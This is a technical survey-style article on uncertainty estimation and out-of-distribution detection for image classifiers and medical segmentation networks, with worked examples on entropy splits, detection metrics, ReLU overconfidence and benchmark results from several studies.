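# Uncertainty estimation and out-of-distribution detection for models of images and other continuous data

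## Uncertainty, unfamiliar inputs and how detection is measured

Uncertainty estimation assigns a model's output a number for how much a user should trust it. Out-of-distribution (OOD) detection is the narrower task of deciding whether an input comes from the same distribution as the training data (in-distribution, or ID) or from a different one. Both matter because a neural network returns an answer for any array of numbers of the right size, even one that resembles nothing in its training set.

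Graham, Tudosiu and colleagues (2022), in *Transformer-based out-of-distribution detection for clinically safe segmentation*, trained networks to outline bleeding on head CT scans, then tested them on scans of the liver, colon, lung, prostate and other targets. These scans came from ten collections, with up to 22 from each. None was a head CT, so every haemorrhage the networks outlined in them was false. The researchers gave each outlined lesion a confidence score in three standard ways. With all three methods, the scores of false lesions overlapped with those of real lesions in head scans, so a hospital could not have caught the wrong scans by setting a threshold on confidence.

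On those scans, the prediction was wrong, the model's confidence was too high, and the input came from another distribution. These problems need not occur together. An ordinary head scan with a faint bleed is in-distribution, but a prediction about it may still deserve low confidence. Head scans with some added noise are strictly out of distribution, yet the confidence scores still separated true lesions from false ones fairly well on such scans.

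In *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*, Li, Lu and colleagues (2025) distinguish a classifier's uncertainty about a label from whether the input comes from outside the training distribution. A classifier trained only on cats and dogs may confidently call an aeroplane a dog, because its training did not reward features that distinguish aeroplanes from both. Its output distribution expresses uncertainty about which of the two labels to assign, assuming that one of them fits. In *A Call to Reflect on Evaluation Practices for Failure Detection*, Jaeger, Lüth and colleagues (2022) object that most OOD research gives catching a classifier's mistakes as its purpose, but tests whether a score can identify inputs from outside the training distribution, whether or not the classifier gets them wrong. The two criticisms are compatible, and which question matters depends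 on what users do with flagged inputs. A clinic that only wants to avoid bad outlines has little reason to reject an unusual scan that the network handles well.

### Kinds of shift

Under covariate shift, the input shows a familiar kind of thing that looks different from the training examples, such as a head scan from another machine. One of the model's possible outputs is still correct. Under semantic shift, the input shows a kind of thing absent from training, so every available label is wrong.

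Jaeger and colleagues illustrate the range of unfamiliar inputs with a classifier for apes and bears. An ape of a breed missing from the training data still belongs to one of the classifier's classes. A meerkat belongs to neither class, but classifying it is still part of the general task of distinguishing animals, so it counts as near-OOD, meaning it closely resembles the training data. A photograph of a house number is far-OOD.

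Papers use "near-OOD" and "far-OOD" inconsistently. Li, Lu and colleagues treat near and far as degrees of semantic shift. Graham and colleagues applied 15 corruptions (such as noise, flips, missing slices, skull stripping and rescaled intensities) to each of 47 head scans and called the results "near-OOD", though this is covariate shift. Jaeger and colleagues object to calling new classes "near", because many covariate shifts are nearer still and OOD benchmarks mostly leave those shifts out. A good result on "near-OOD data" is therefore hard to interpret without knowing what the data were.

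It is also not obvious that a detector should flag covariate shift, since many users would prefer a model that handles a noisy image to one that rejects it. Designers of image networks try to keep predictions stable under such changes, and Li, Lu and colleagues point out that this stability makes the predictions a poor way to detect the changes.

### Where the uncertainty comes from

Aleatoric uncertainty comes from randomness in the data, and more data of the same kind would not remove it. If the edge of a bleed is blurred on CT, ten thousand more CT scans will leave it blurred. Epistemic uncertainty is uncertainty about which model is right, and more data would reduce it. Gillis and Trappenberg (2026), in *Uncertainty quantification for trustworthy deep learning*, a survey of the field, call the split a modelling convention because the same variability can fall on either side, depending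 on the class of models and the features one allows. For example, adding an MRI scan of the same patient may show that part of the uncertainty about the bleed's edge came from missing information.

Estimating epistemic uncertainty requires more than one plausible model, or a substitute for a set of them. Four tools for this recur in the experiments on images and scans.

Softmax confidence needs only one network and no extra computation. The softmax function turns a classifier's raw output scores, called logits, into positive numbers that add up to 1, and the largest of these is the confidence. Softmax confidence is the baseline for other methods, although classifiers often give high confidence to images unlike their training data.

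A deep ensemble consists of several networks with the same design, each trained separately from different random starting weights. The average of their outputs is the prediction, and their disagreement serves as an estimate of epistemic uncertainty. Ensembles commonly have five members, which requires five times the computation of a single network. Gillis and Trappenberg treat ensembles as the standard for judging other methods.

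Dropout switches off random units of a network during training, so that no part of the network depends too heavily on another. Monte Carlo dropout continues to do this at test time and runs the same input through the network several times. This requires only one training run, but the thinned networks are similar to one another, and the method tends to underestimate epistemic uncertainty far from the training data.

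The Laplace approximation starts from a trained network and measures how steeply the training loss rises as the weights move away from their learned values. It then puts a Gaussian distribution over the weights that is wider in directions where the loss rises more slowly. Practitioners usually apply it only to the last layer, which leaves out uncertainty about the features fed into that layer.

### Splitting the uncertainty of a classifier

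For classes, the usual accounting runs through entropy, H(p) = −Σ p log₂ p, which measures in bits how evenly a distribution spreads over the options. It is 0 when one class has all the probability and 1 for an even split between two. Suppose that N models (ensemble members, or dropout passes) give the distributions p₁ to p_N for one input, with average q. Then

H(q) = (1/N) Σ H(pᵢ) + I

The left side is the total uncertainty. On the right, the average entropy of the individual predictions represents the aleatoric part. The remainder, I, represents the epistemic part and is the mutual information between the predicted class and the choice of model.

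If two ensemble members predict (0.9, 0.1) and (0.1, 0.9), their average is (0.5, 0.5) and the total uncertainty is 1 bit. Each prediction has an entropy of 0.47 bits, which is the aleatoric part, and the remaining 0.53 bits are epistemic. If both members had predicted (0.5, 0.5), the total would still be 1 bit, but all of it would be aleatoric. If both predict (0.9, 0.1) for an image of something absent from their training data, the epistemic part is zero, because the formula measures only disagreement between members and doesn't reflect errors they all share.

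Small ensembles also distort the figures. Christensen, Hannemose and colleagues (2026) show in *Structural Limits of the Information-Theoretic Uncertainty Decomposition* that the epistemic part of total uncertainty cannot exceed the logarithm of the number of classes or the number of models, whichever is smaller. With five models and a thousand classes, epistemic uncertainty can therefore be at most 2.3 bits, while total uncertainty can reach nearly 10.

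Another constraint applies when confident members agree. Suppose one member predicts (1, 0) and the other (0.9, 0.1). The total uncertainty is 0.29 bits, of which 0.23 are aleatoric and 0.05 epistemic (the figures are rounded). A proof by Christensen and colleagues for the two-class case implies that no other pair of predictions with that total has a larger epistemic part. When all members are confident enough of the same class, the calculation always makes the aleatoric part larger than the epistemic part, whatever the real source of the doubt, whereas members that are fully confident of different classes have no aleatoric part.

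Christensen and colleagues found that aleatoric uncertainty made up most of the total in trained networks too. They trained image classifiers of 4 to 41 million parameters on two small image datasets, holding back three classes from each as OOD inputs. The epistemic share of total uncertainty fell as the networks grew, to about 20% for the largest, and the aleatoric score often detected the held-back classes better than the epistemic score did. Larger networks were still better at detection overall, but the shrinking epistemic share makes it hard to interpret the two scores as measuring separate things.

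*An Isotropic Approach to Efficient Uncertainty Quantification with Gradient Norms* (2026) lists other objections to using mutual information, including that it does not reach its maximum under complete ignorance. The paper instead splits the variance for each class. For a class with predicted probability p, the aleatoric part is the average of p(1 − p) over the models, and the epistemic part is the variance of p. For the two members that predict 0.9 and 0.1, the aleatoric part is 0.09 and the epistemic part is 0.16, for a total of 0.25. The epistemic share is therefore 64%, compared with 53% using entropy.

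Even a perfect estimate of epistemic uncertainty would not show whether an input came from the training distribution. With unlimited training data, uncertainty about the right model vanishes, but inputs from outside that distribution still exist. Li, Lu and colleagues tested this by using a last-layer Laplace approximation to classify aeroplanes, dogs and trucks. As they added training data, the distribution over weights contracted and OOD detection got worse, approaching that of a single network with fixed weights. The experiment is small and concerns only the last layer, but the argument does not depend on either limitation.

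### When the output is a continuous number

If each model predicts a mean μᵢ and a variance σᵢ² instead of class probabilities, the law of total variance does the splitting:

total variance = average of the σᵢ² + variance of the μᵢ

The average of the networks' variances is the aleatoric part, and the variance of their means is the epistemic part. Suppose one network puts the width of a lesion at 20 mm with a standard deviation of 1 mm, and another at 26 mm with a standard deviation of 3 mm. The aleatoric part is (1 + 9)/2 = 5 mm². The means lie 3 mm either side of 23 mm, so the epistemic part is 9 mm², and the total is 14 mm². Software may report the square roots instead, as in the formulas in the *Theory Guide* for Lightning UQ Box, an open-source toolbox. Here those are 2.2 mm and 3 mm, which do not add up to the total standard deviation of 3.7 mm because only the variances add.

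Epistemic variance measures only how much the networks' mean predictions differ, so it can miss other kinds of disagreement. Suppose one network predicts a width of either 10 mm or 30 mm, with equal probability, and another predicts a single broad peak centred on 20 mm. Both means are 20 mm, so the epistemic variance is zero even though the two predicted distributions are quite different. *A Mutual Information Lower Bound for Multimodal Regression Active Learning* (2026) therefore recommends using an entropy-based split alongside the variance, because mutual information depends on the whole shape of each prediction.

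Differential entropy, the entropy of a continuous quantity, depends on the units of measurement and can be negative. For a Gaussian it equals ½ log(2πeσ²), the formula that *(Implicit) Ensembles of Ensembles* (2024) uses to connect variance with mutual information. A standard deviation of 1 mm gives 2.05 bits, but expressing the same uncertainty about the lesion in centimetres, so that σ is 0.1, gives −1.27 bits. The second value is negative because entropy averages the negative logarithm of the density, and a narrow distribution can have a density above 1 per unit of length. Mutual information does not depend on the units, because it is the difference between two entropies that shift by the same amount. The aleatoric term does, so a "low" aleatoric entropy for a continuous output is meaningful only in comparison with another value in the same units.

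### Density, dequantisation and bits per dimension

A density model is trained to estimate how training images are distributed. A new image with a low density under the model can then be flagged as out-of-distribution. A density is a probability per unit of volume, so unlike a probability, it can exceed 1. For example, if a length is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 0.5 mm, its density in that range is 2 per mm. Integrating the density over a region gives the probability of that region.

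An image's density also depends on the coordinates used to describe it. If brightness is replaced by its logarithm, the density at each point is multiplied by the brightness there. This raises the density of bright images relative to dark ones and can reverse the ranking of two images. Li, Lu and colleagues contrast this with the ratio of the density for unfamiliar inputs to the density for familiar ones, which is the same in any coordinates. Detection requires this ratio, but a model of the familiar data supplies only the density for familiar inputs.

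Digital images add a complication, because their values are not continuous at all. An 8-bit pixel takes one of 256 whole-number values. A flexible density fitted straight to such data can put an ever narrower and taller spike on each whole number, and its score rises without limit while it learns nothing about pictures. The remedy, dequantisation, is to add random noise to every pixel value before fitting, typically uniform between 0 and 1. Each whole number then fills an interval of width 1, and the integral of the density over that interval is a true probability for the original value. Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues (2018), in *Do Deep Generative Models Know What They Don't Know?*, who trained all their models with input noise, give the inequality behind it:

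log ∫ p(x + δ) p(δ) dδ ≥ average of log p(x + δ)

where δ is the noise. The right side is what training maximises. With uniform noise the left side is the log-probability of the discrete image, so the training score never flatters the model. People call the result a log-likelihood all the same.

Log-likelihoods of whole images are unwieldy, so researchers report bits per dimension (BPD), which is the negative log-likelihood in base 2 divided by the number of input values. A lower BPD means a more likely image. A model that treated all 256 pixel values as equally probable would score 8. A colour image of 32 by 32 pixels has 3,072 values, so a difference of 1 BPD between two such images corresponds to a factor of 2³⁰⁷² in likelihood. One model of Nalisnick and colleagues averaged 3.46 BPD, or about 10,600 bits per image, on test images of this size from the same collection as its training images.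 Rescaling the pixels from 0–256 to 0–1 lowers the BPD by exactly 8, so figures are comparable only if they use the same pixel scale. Even on the same scale, such models can assign higher likelihoods to unfamiliar images than to familiar ones.

### Calibration, AUROC and FPR@95

A classifier is calibrated if its confidence matches its accuracy, so that 80% of the predictions it makes with 80% confidence are right. Expected calibration error measures the mismatch by sorting predictions into bins by confidence and averaging the gap between confidence and accuracy, weighted by the size of each bin. If 80 of 100 predictions at 0.9 confidence are right, and 60 of 100 at 0.6 are right, the gaps are 0.1 and 0 and the error is 0.05. The result depends somewhat on the choice of bins. Temperature scaling improves calibration with little computation by dividing all the logits by one constant fitted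 on held-out data. Gillis and Trappenberg warn that this corrects confidence only on familiar data, and that a model calibrated on such data can remain confidently wrong after the data shifts.

Detection needs different measures because the goal is to give unfamiliar, out-of-distribution (OOD) inputs higher OOD scores than familiar, in-distribution (ID) ones. AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, is the probability that a random OOD input gets a higher OOD score than a random ID input. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1. FPR@95, a false positive rate, is the share of OOD inputs accepted when the threshold is set to accept 95% of ID inputs.

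Suppose that twenty ID scans have OOD scores of 1, 2, 3 and so on up to 20, and that five OOD scans score 12.5, 18.5, 19.5, 25 and 30. The OOD scan has the higher score in 12 + 18 + 19 + 20 + 20 = 89 of the 100 pairs of one ID and one OOD scan, so the AUROC is 0.89. To accept 95% of the ID scans, the detector must accept scores up to 19. Two of the five OOD scans score below that, so FPR@95 is 40%. If the OOD scores were instead 9.5, 25, 25, 25 and 25, the AUROC would still be 0.89, but FPR@95 would be 20%. A detector with a good AUROC can still accept many OOD inputs, so it is useful to have both numbers.

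For a sense of scale, Vasiliuk, Frolova and colleagues (2023), in *Limitations of Out-of-Distribution Detection in 3D Medical Image Segmentation*, designed several shifts of the sort that clinics meet. Among methods not built for segmentation, the best averaged a false positive rate of 0.59 at a 95% true positive rate. The best of the segmentation methods averaged 0.31. (An author who counts OOD inputs as the positive class reports something else under the same name: the share of familiar inputs rejected when the detector catches 95% of the foreign ones.)

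Neither measure accounts for how rare foreign inputs are. If one scan in a thousand shows the wrong organ, a threshold that accepts 95% of proper scans raises about 50 false alarms for each scan of the wrong organ, and may still miss that scan.

Researchers also use AUROC to measure how well confidence separates right predictions from wrong ones, so a reader has to check which task a paper means. Graham and colleagues used it to test whether confidence separates true lesions from false ones within damaged head scans. When they rescaled the intensities, the AUROC of all three methods fell to 0.36 or below, which means false lesions tended to have higher confidence than true ones. Improving at one task does not mean improving at the other. In *From Misclassifications to Outliers*, Li, Sha and colleagues (2026) trained two copies of a network on a set of small photographs, one of them with CutMix,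 which pastes pieces of training images into each other. CutMix made the network better at detecting handwritten digits as unfamiliar but made its confidence less useful for spotting its own mistakes on photographs.

Their remedy is to use two scores, each with its own threshold, one to decide whether an input is familiar and one to decide whether to trust the label. The extra OOD score helped noticeably when the OOD inputs were far from the training data, but it added little to plain softmax confidence on near-OOD inputs. This agrees with the large comparison by Jaeger and colleagues, in which softmax confidence, the simplest score in the field, was best overall at detecting a classifier's failures.

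## ImageNet classifiers: convolutional networks and transformers

Softmax confidence and the alternative scores need only a trained classifier, usually a convolutional network or a vision transformer (ViT). A convolutional network slides small filters across the image, so each of its early features depends on a small group of neighbouring pixels. The best-known family is the ResNet, which has shortcuts around its layers and is named for its number of layers (ResNet-18, ResNet-50). A ViT cuts the image into square patches, often 16 pixels wide, and uses an operation called attention to update each patch's features with information from all the others. Researchers most often train both kinds on ImageNet-1k, a collection of more than a million photographs in 1,000 classes.

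Convolutional networks and transformers both reduce the image to a list of numbers, its features, and a final linear layer computes one logit per class from these features. An out-of-distribution detector can use the logits or the features.

### Scores from logits and features

Softmax confidence is also called the maximum softmax probability (MSP). It depends only on the differences between logits. With three classes, the logits (10, 5, 5) and (5, 0, 0) both give an MSP of 0.987, although each logit in the first set is 5 higher. The maximum logit score distinguishes the two sets because it skips the softmax and uses the largest logit, here 10 or 5.

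The energy score uses all the logits f₁ to f_K:

S(x) = log(e^f₁ + … + e^f_K)

Papers usually put a minus sign in front of S, so that familiar inputs have low energy. When one logit is far above the rest, S is almost equal to the maximum logit. The two scores differ when many classes have moderate logits. With 1,000 classes, an image with one logit of 10 and the others at 0 has S = 10.04, while an image with every logit at 5 has S = 11.9. The second image is therefore more familiar by energy, even though the classifier assigns every label the same probability. MSP and the maximum logit rank the first image as more familiar.

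The Mahalanobis distance ignores the logits. It requires the mean feature vector μ_c of the training images in each class c, and a covariance matrix Σ that describes how features vary around their class means. A new image with features e gets

D(x) = the smallest value over c of (e − μ_c)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (e − μ_c)

and a large D marks it as OOD. The inverse covariance puts each deviation in proportion to the usual variation in that direction. If the features vary independently, a deviation of 2 adds 1 to D where the standard deviation is 2, and adds 16 where it is 0.5.

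### Why confidence grows far from the data

Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf (2018), in *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data*, proved that MSP must fail on some inputs for a broad class of networks. A ReLU is an activation function that replaces negative numbers with zero and leaves positive numbers unchanged. A network of linear layers (including convolutions and shortcuts) with ReLUs between them, and perhaps some pooling, divides the input space into finitely many regions with flat boundaries. Within each region, every logit is a constant plus a weighted sum of the input values.

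The proof follows a ray from the origin, which means the inputs αx for a fixed x and a growing factor α. The regions are convex, so a ray that has left one cannot return to it. Since there are finitely many regions, the ray must eventually stay in one of them for good. From then on, the logit of class k is

f_k(αx) = α(v_k · x) + a_k

where v_k and a_k are fixed. Each logit now changes at a constant rate along the ray. Unless two classes tie for the fastest rate, one class pulls ahead, and its lead over every other class grows in proportion to α. The softmax probability of the leading class is

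1 / (1 + the sum of e^(−lead) over the other classes)

Every term in that sum shrinks to zero, so the confidence tends to 1. The theorem's one condition is that no two classes have identical weights v in the region. Hein and colleagues think a normally trained network is very unlikely to violate it.

Suppose there are two classes and the larger logit's lead over the other grows by 0.5 per unit of distance. Ignoring the constants, the confidence is 0.62 at distance 1, 0.993 at distance 10 and 0.99995 at distance 20. Temperature scaling does not help, because dividing the logits by 2 only halves the lead, and the network still reaches 0.993 at distance 20 instead of 10.

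By the same algebra, if the leading logit rises along the ray, the maximum logit and the energy score S rise too, so they also rate the distant input as familiar. The features also grow in proportion to α, so the Mahalanobis distance grows with α² and correctly marks the input as unfamiliar, which makes it safer than the logit scores on this problem.

Hein and colleagues also analysed radial basis function networks, which do not have the problem. The logits of these networks are sums of bump-shaped functions centred on the training examples. Far from all the examples, these functions are close to zero, so every class gets nearly the same probability.

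### Bounded pixels and normalisation layers

Pixel values have a maximum, so a real image cannot lie arbitrarily far along a ray and the theorem does not strictly apply to it. Hein and colleagues tested whether the problem still occurs. They trained a small convolutional network on MNIST (handwritten digits) and ResNets on SVHN (photographed house numbers), CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 (small photographs in 10 and 100 classes). Then they multiplied images of random noise by the smallest factor that brought the network's confidence to 99.9%. The median factor ranged from 1.5 for MNIST to 28.1 for SVHN.

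Most of the resulting arrays were not valid images. But when the researchers clipped the scaled noise back to the permitted pixel range, all four networks still gave more than 95% confidence to at least 98.7% of the noise images. At the median factor for CIFAR-10, 8.1, clipping would push about 88% of the values to their maximum and leave a mostly white picture with coloured specks, fairly similar to what an overexposed camera could produce.

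The argument still holds for networks with batch normalisation, which is standard in ResNets. At test time, batch normalisation subtracts and divides by stored constants, so the logits remain weighted sums within each region. Layer normalisation, which vision transformers normally use, changes the argument because it rescales the numbers for each patch by their own mean and standard deviation. Multiplying all of them by 10 therefore leaves the output unchanged. The last layer normalisation usually comes just before the final linear layer, which limits the length of the features and so the size of the logits. Along a ray, the normalised values approach fixed values, so the logits do too, and the confidence approaches some number below 1.

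That number can still be very close to 1. With 768 features, a common width, the normalised list has a length of about 28 before any learned rescaling. If the weights for two classes differ by a vector of length 0.5, their logits can differ by up to 14, which is enough for a confidence of 0.999999. With layer normalisation, the proof that a network must become certain no longer applies, but the normalisation doesn't itself make the network uncertain. It also bounds the Mahalanobis distance, which therefore loses its advantage along a ray. Whether transformers are better detectors in practice has to be tested by experiment.

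### Ensembles and pretraining

Before the recent large comparisons, researchers had put their hopes mainly in combining networks and in training on more data.

In *Can You Trust Your Model's Uncertainty?*, Ovadia, Fertig and colleagues (2019) corrupted test images with increasing levels of blur, noise and similar damage. Every method they compared became less reliable as the damage increased. Deep ensembles were the most reliable overall, and about five members gave most of the benefit. Temperature scaling, fitted on clean images, worked well on those but did worse than other methods as the damage increased. These results concern covariate shift, so they do not show how an ensemble handles an image that belongs to none of the known classes.

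Fort, Ren and Lakshminarayanan (2021), in *Exploring the Limits of Out-of-Distribution Detection*, tested how well networks trained to classify CIFAR-100 detect images from unseen classes, using CIFAR-10 as a near-OOD set. A vision transformer pretrained on ImageNet-21k, a larger version of ImageNet with about 21,000 classes, raised the best AUROC from about 0.85 to more than 0.96.

Some of that gain may come from the transformer having learned about the "unseen" classes before the test, since ImageNet-21k contains everyday animals and vehicles like those in CIFAR-10. Li and colleagues found the same effect in a larger comparison of 54 networks, which covered nine designs and six kinds of pretraining and used MSP as the score. Detection improved roughly in line with classification accuracy up to about 75%. Above that, networks with almost the same accuracy differed considerably in detection,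 and those pretrained on ImageNet-21k were far better at detecting one OOD set, which consisted of ImageNet-21k images.

### How many unfamiliar images get through

ImageNet-OOD contains only classes that do not overlap in meaning with the 1,000 classes of ImageNet-1k. Li and colleagues also used Textures, close-up pictures of patterns such as stripes, and iNaturalist, photographs of living species. They measured FPR@95 for 14 networks on each dataset. MSP accepted 66.5% of the OOD images on average, and the averages for the maximum logit, the energy score and the entropy of the predicted probabilities were also above 60%.

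The averages hide large differences between networks. The table gives FPR@95 for five of them. ConvNeXt V2 is a modern convolutional design, and DINOv2 is a method for training transformers on a huge collection of unlabeled images.

| Network | ImageNet-OOD, MSP | ImageNet-OOD, maximum logit | Textures, MSP | Textures, maximum logit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | 83% | 85% | 71% | 57% |
| ResNet-50 | 77% | 80% | 66% | 54% |
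| ViT-S/16 | 80% | 80% | 67% | 58% |
| ConvNeXt V2-L | 70% | 71% | 55% | 47% |
| ViT-G/14 with DINOv2 | 56% | 45% | 48% | 34% |

ResNet-50 and ViT-S/16 are similar in size, were both trained on ImageNet-1k, and perform about equally well. The large differences between networks are associated with size and training data. The DINOv2 network is the best of the five by a wide margin, but a detector that uses its maximum logit still accepts almost half of the ImageNet-OOD images as in-distribution. The choice of score matters more on Textures than on ImageNet-OOD, where the maximum logit is slightly worse than MSP for most of these networks.

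Logit scores can miss out-of-distribution images, and they can also wrongly flag images from the training distribution. Many ImageNet photographs show objects from several classes, so networks have low confidence in any single label for them. Li and colleagues used human annotations to find these photographs, and logit scores distinguished them from ImageNet-OOD with an AUROC of only around 0.6.

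A network can also be confident about an image that has no correct label. On the striped images in Textures, the logit scores did about as well as guessing. In a smaller experiment, Li and colleagues trained a simple convolutional network to tell cars from trucks, then tested it on dogs. The network classified the dogs as trucks, with the same spread of confidence as for real trucks, so no confidence threshold could have separated the two.

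### Missing information or a poor score

A detector can fail because the features don't capture the difference between familiar and unfamiliar images, or because its score doesn't use that difference. To separate these cases, Li and colleagues trained an "oracle", a linear classifier, on the features of both ID and OOD images and tested it on held-out images of both kinds. A real detector has no access to the OOD images in advance. If even the oracle cannot tell the two kinds apart, they call the features indistinguishable and treat the remaining error as irreducible.

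To see how much of the rest comes from irrelevant features, they then recomputed the Mahalanobis distance using only the main directions in which the ID and OOD features vary. For each OOD set, they kept the number of directions (between 32 and 256) that worked best. This raised the AUROC by more than 10 percentage points on average over two ResNets and two vision transformers. For the transformers, it closed nearly all of the gap to the oracle.

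The difficulty is choosing which directions to keep. The 32 directions that helped ViT-S/16 detect ImageNet-OOD made it worse at detecting Textures and iNaturalist. Two refinements of the Mahalanobis distance are designed to discount irrelevant directions using only familiar data. They helped with ResNets but made little difference or did harm with transformers. Adding MSP and the Mahalanobis distance together helped some networks on Textures but gave no clear advantage on the other two sets.

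Indistinguishable features are easiest to see when the classifier has few classes. Li and colleagues trained a ResNet-18 to recognise aeroplanes, cats and trucks, with 95% test accuracy. With dogs as the OOD class, the Mahalanobis distance had an AUROC of 0.537. The network had learned features that separate cats from aeroplanes and trucks, and dogs share most of those features.

A network trained on more classes and more data has to learn more distinctions, and this kind of error shrinks, but slowly. Even for the DINOv2 transformer, the oracle's AUROC on ImageNet-OOD was below 95%.

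Calling that remainder "irreducible" is too strong, because the oracle is linear. If familiar features formed a ball surrounded by unfamiliar ones, a linear classifier would do no better than guessing, while the Mahalanobis distance would separate them perfectly. Feature vectors with hundreds of entries probably aren't arranged that way, but the 5% is still an estimate, not a limit on every possible detector. For the largest networks, the gap between the oracle and the best practical score matters more, and it stayed large.

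### Is it the wrong question?

Li and colleagues conclude that classifiers are trained for the wrong task, and that no better score will fix this. They are right that classifiers can't guarantee detection, since a classifier learns only to tell the familiar classes apart. But their own experiments with large networks suggest a less final conclusion. If a linear classifier can find most of the difference between in-distribution and out-of-distribution images in DINOv2's features, then training has put most of the necessary information there, even though that was not its objective. The detector still needs a way to determine which differences matter.

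Outlier exposure tries to supply that knowledge. The network trains on its usual images and, at the same time, on a collection of outliers for which it should give every class the same probability:

loss = (error on labelled images) + λ × (distance from equal probabilities on outliers)

where λ sets how much the outliers count. Hein and colleagues trained networks in a closely related way, with artificial noise as the outliers. Their CIFAR-10 network became perfect at detecting noise of the same kind, and FPR@95 on house numbers fell from 78% to 15%. On CIFAR-100, whose photographs resemble those of CIFAR-10 much more closely, it stayed at 72%.

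After the noise training, the network also remained overconfident on images close to the noise. A search near each noise image for the most confidently classified variant found an average confidence of 0.985. A second version of the training, which included such a search, lowered this to 0.112. But training on noise did almost nothing to make the network less confident on photographs of new things, and FPR@95 on CIFAR-100 was still 71% with the second version.

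Li and colleagues found, using a ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-10, that real photographs make better outliers for detecting other photographs. Detection improved for most of the sets with new classes, but not for handwritten digits. However, accuracy fell by more than 10% on familiar classes in unfamiliar form, such as blurred images or pictures from other collections. Hein and colleagues had seen almost no change in ordinary test error, but ordinary test error doesn't measure this drop. A network that has learned to give low confidence to anything unusual will also give low confidence to unusual images of familiar classes.

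Adding a class for "anything else" has similar limits. Li and colleagues trained a network on keyboards and porcupines, with cups and skyscrapers as examples of anything else. The network then recognised bottles and cans as foreign, but did not reliably recognise hamsters and mice, which are closer to porcupines, as foreign.

When the training outliers come from the same classes as the test outliers, very few are enough. Fort and colleagues gave their pretrained transformer a single image from each OOD class, and the AUROC on CIFAR-10 rose to 0.987. With ten images per class it exceeded 0.99. This fits the oracle experiment, since a pretrained network already has the relevant features and a few examples can identify them. These figures apply only to detectors trained on the kinds of outliers they will meet. Such training is possible in a factory whose usual contaminants are known, but mostly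 not for a self-driving car on an open road.

### What theory allows

Fang, Li and colleagues (2022), in *Is Out-of-Distribution Detection Learnable?*, asked whether any learning method could do without this extra knowledge. Their learner sees only labelled ID examples. It succeeds if its error approaches the lowest error its class of models permits as the number of examples grows, for every OOD distribution in an allowed range. They proved that no learner can succeed in several settings, including ones where ID and OOD inputs can overlap.

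Suppose, for example, that half of all inputs are OOD and that 40% of familiar images fall in a certain region of the input space. If 10% of OOD images also fall there, a detector should accept images from the region, because rejecting them would lose 40% of the familiar images, while accepting them lets in only 10% of the OOD ones. If 90% of OOD images fall there, the detector should reject images from the region. The training data are identical in both cases, so no method can choose correctly in both.

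Fang and colleagues also found cases where learning is possible. In one, familiar and unfamiliar inputs never overlap, the number of possible inputs is finite, and the models are flexible enough. Digital images meet the second condition, but the number of possible colour images of 224 by 224 pixels has more than 362,000 digits, so a guarantee that holds "with enough examples" is of little use for a real training set. In practice, a detector needs some assumption about the inputs it will receive. Pretraining and outlier exposure both introduce one, usually implicitly.

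### A test on a sorting machine

Benchmarks made from web photographs have faults that make all these figures harder to interpret. Some OOD sets for ImageNet contain objects from ImageNet's own classes, such as an aeroplane in a picture of the sky, and the benchmark counts it as an error when a detector correctly accepts such a picture. Krumpl, Avenhaus and Possegger (2026) avoided this in *ICONIC-444* by taking new photographs. They dropped objects past the camera of an industrial sorting machine and collected 3.1 million images of 444 kinds of object, most of them food.

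Krumpl and colleagues trained ResNet-18 and a compact transformer from scratch to distinguish seven almond products, 12 varieties of wheat, 29 kinds of seeds and kernels, or 324 kinds of food. Near-OOD images showed other food, and far-OOD images showed things like glass and stones. The "extreme" set came from ImageNet and other public collections, and the synthetic set contained noise, plain colours and simulated camera faults. They tried 22 detection methods, and the table gives the average FPR@95 for five of them.

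| Score | Near-OOD | Far-OOD | Extreme | Synthetic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MSP | 69% | 61% | 57% | 62% |
| Maximum logit | 59% | 49% | 55% | 54% |
| Energy | 60% | 49% | 56% | 54% |
| Mahalanobis distance | 48% | 37% | 20% | 24% |
| GRAM | 36% | 20% | 0% | 0.4% |

With MSP as the score, networks trained only on food images accepted more than half of the ImageNet photographs and more than half of the artificial patterns. The result by Hein and colleagues about noise is evidently not limited to small datasets. The best method, GRAM, compares correlations among features in a network's intermediate layers with those for training images. It was almost perfect on the easy sets but still accepted a fifth of the foreign objects.

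With ResNet-18 trained on almonds, GRAM accepted 93% of rye flakes, which is perhaps understandable, but also 91% of wood pellets and 58% of cigarette butts. These figures use a threshold that rejects 5% of the good almonds, which is too many for a food producer. At a threshold that keeps 99% of them, GRAM accepted 23% of OOD images on average over the four sets, and MSP accepted 81%.

On the sorting-machine images, ResNet-18 generally did better than the compact transformer with feature-based methods, including GRAM and the Mahalanobis distance, while MSP and the energy score gave similar results for both networks. The comparison isn't quite fair, since the transformer had fewer than half as many weights and was slightly less accurate. Krumpl and colleagues suspect that ResNet-18 also did better because researchers developed most detection methods on ResNets and tuned them to the features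 those networks produce.

Larger networks did not always reject more OOD images. On the almond task with MSP, ViT-B/16 accepted 80% of near-OOD images, while ViT-S/16, which has about a quarter as many weights, accepted 72%.

Krumpl and colleagues trained a small ConvNeXt on images of almonds, both from scratch and after pretraining on ImageNet, and found that the effect of pretraining depended on the detection score. With MSP, the pretrained model accepted 59% of near-OOD images, compared with 84% for the model trained from scratch. With GRAM, pretraining left that share almost unchanged, but the model accepted 40% of far-OOD images instead of 22%.

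The amount of in-distribution training data also matters. Krumpl and colleagues found that training ResNet-18 on fewer images made detection worse, especially for near-OOD and far-OOD objects. This seems to contradict Li and colleagues, who found that adding in-distribution data made detection worse in their experiment with a Laplace approximation. But Li and colleagues kept the features of an ImageNet network fixed and trained only the last layer, so extra data could only reduce the uncertainty about that layer's weights. Krumpl and colleagues trained the whole network, and extra data gave it better features. The result from Li and colleagues therefore doesn't show that detectors in general benefit from having less data.

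Krumpl and colleagues compared their sorting-machine results with those of version 1.5 of OpenOOD, a shared library of detection methods and tests. The methods that led on ImageNet, which clip or rescale the features just before the final layer, were mediocre on the sorting machine. The best methods there measured how far features or their statistics lie from those of the training images.

Krumpl and colleagues attribute the difference to cleaner features. Relative to the spread within each class, the other dataset's classes lie almost three times as far apart as ImageNet's. This explanation is plausible, but they used a different ResNet for each dataset, so the networks may account for part of the difference. The methods tested on ImageNet had AUROCs from 0.51 to 0.81 for near-OOD sets and from 0.54 to 0.97 for far-OOD sets. The choice of method can therefore determine whether a detector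 is useful or barely better than chance, and a ranking of methods on one dataset is a poor guide to choosing a method for another.

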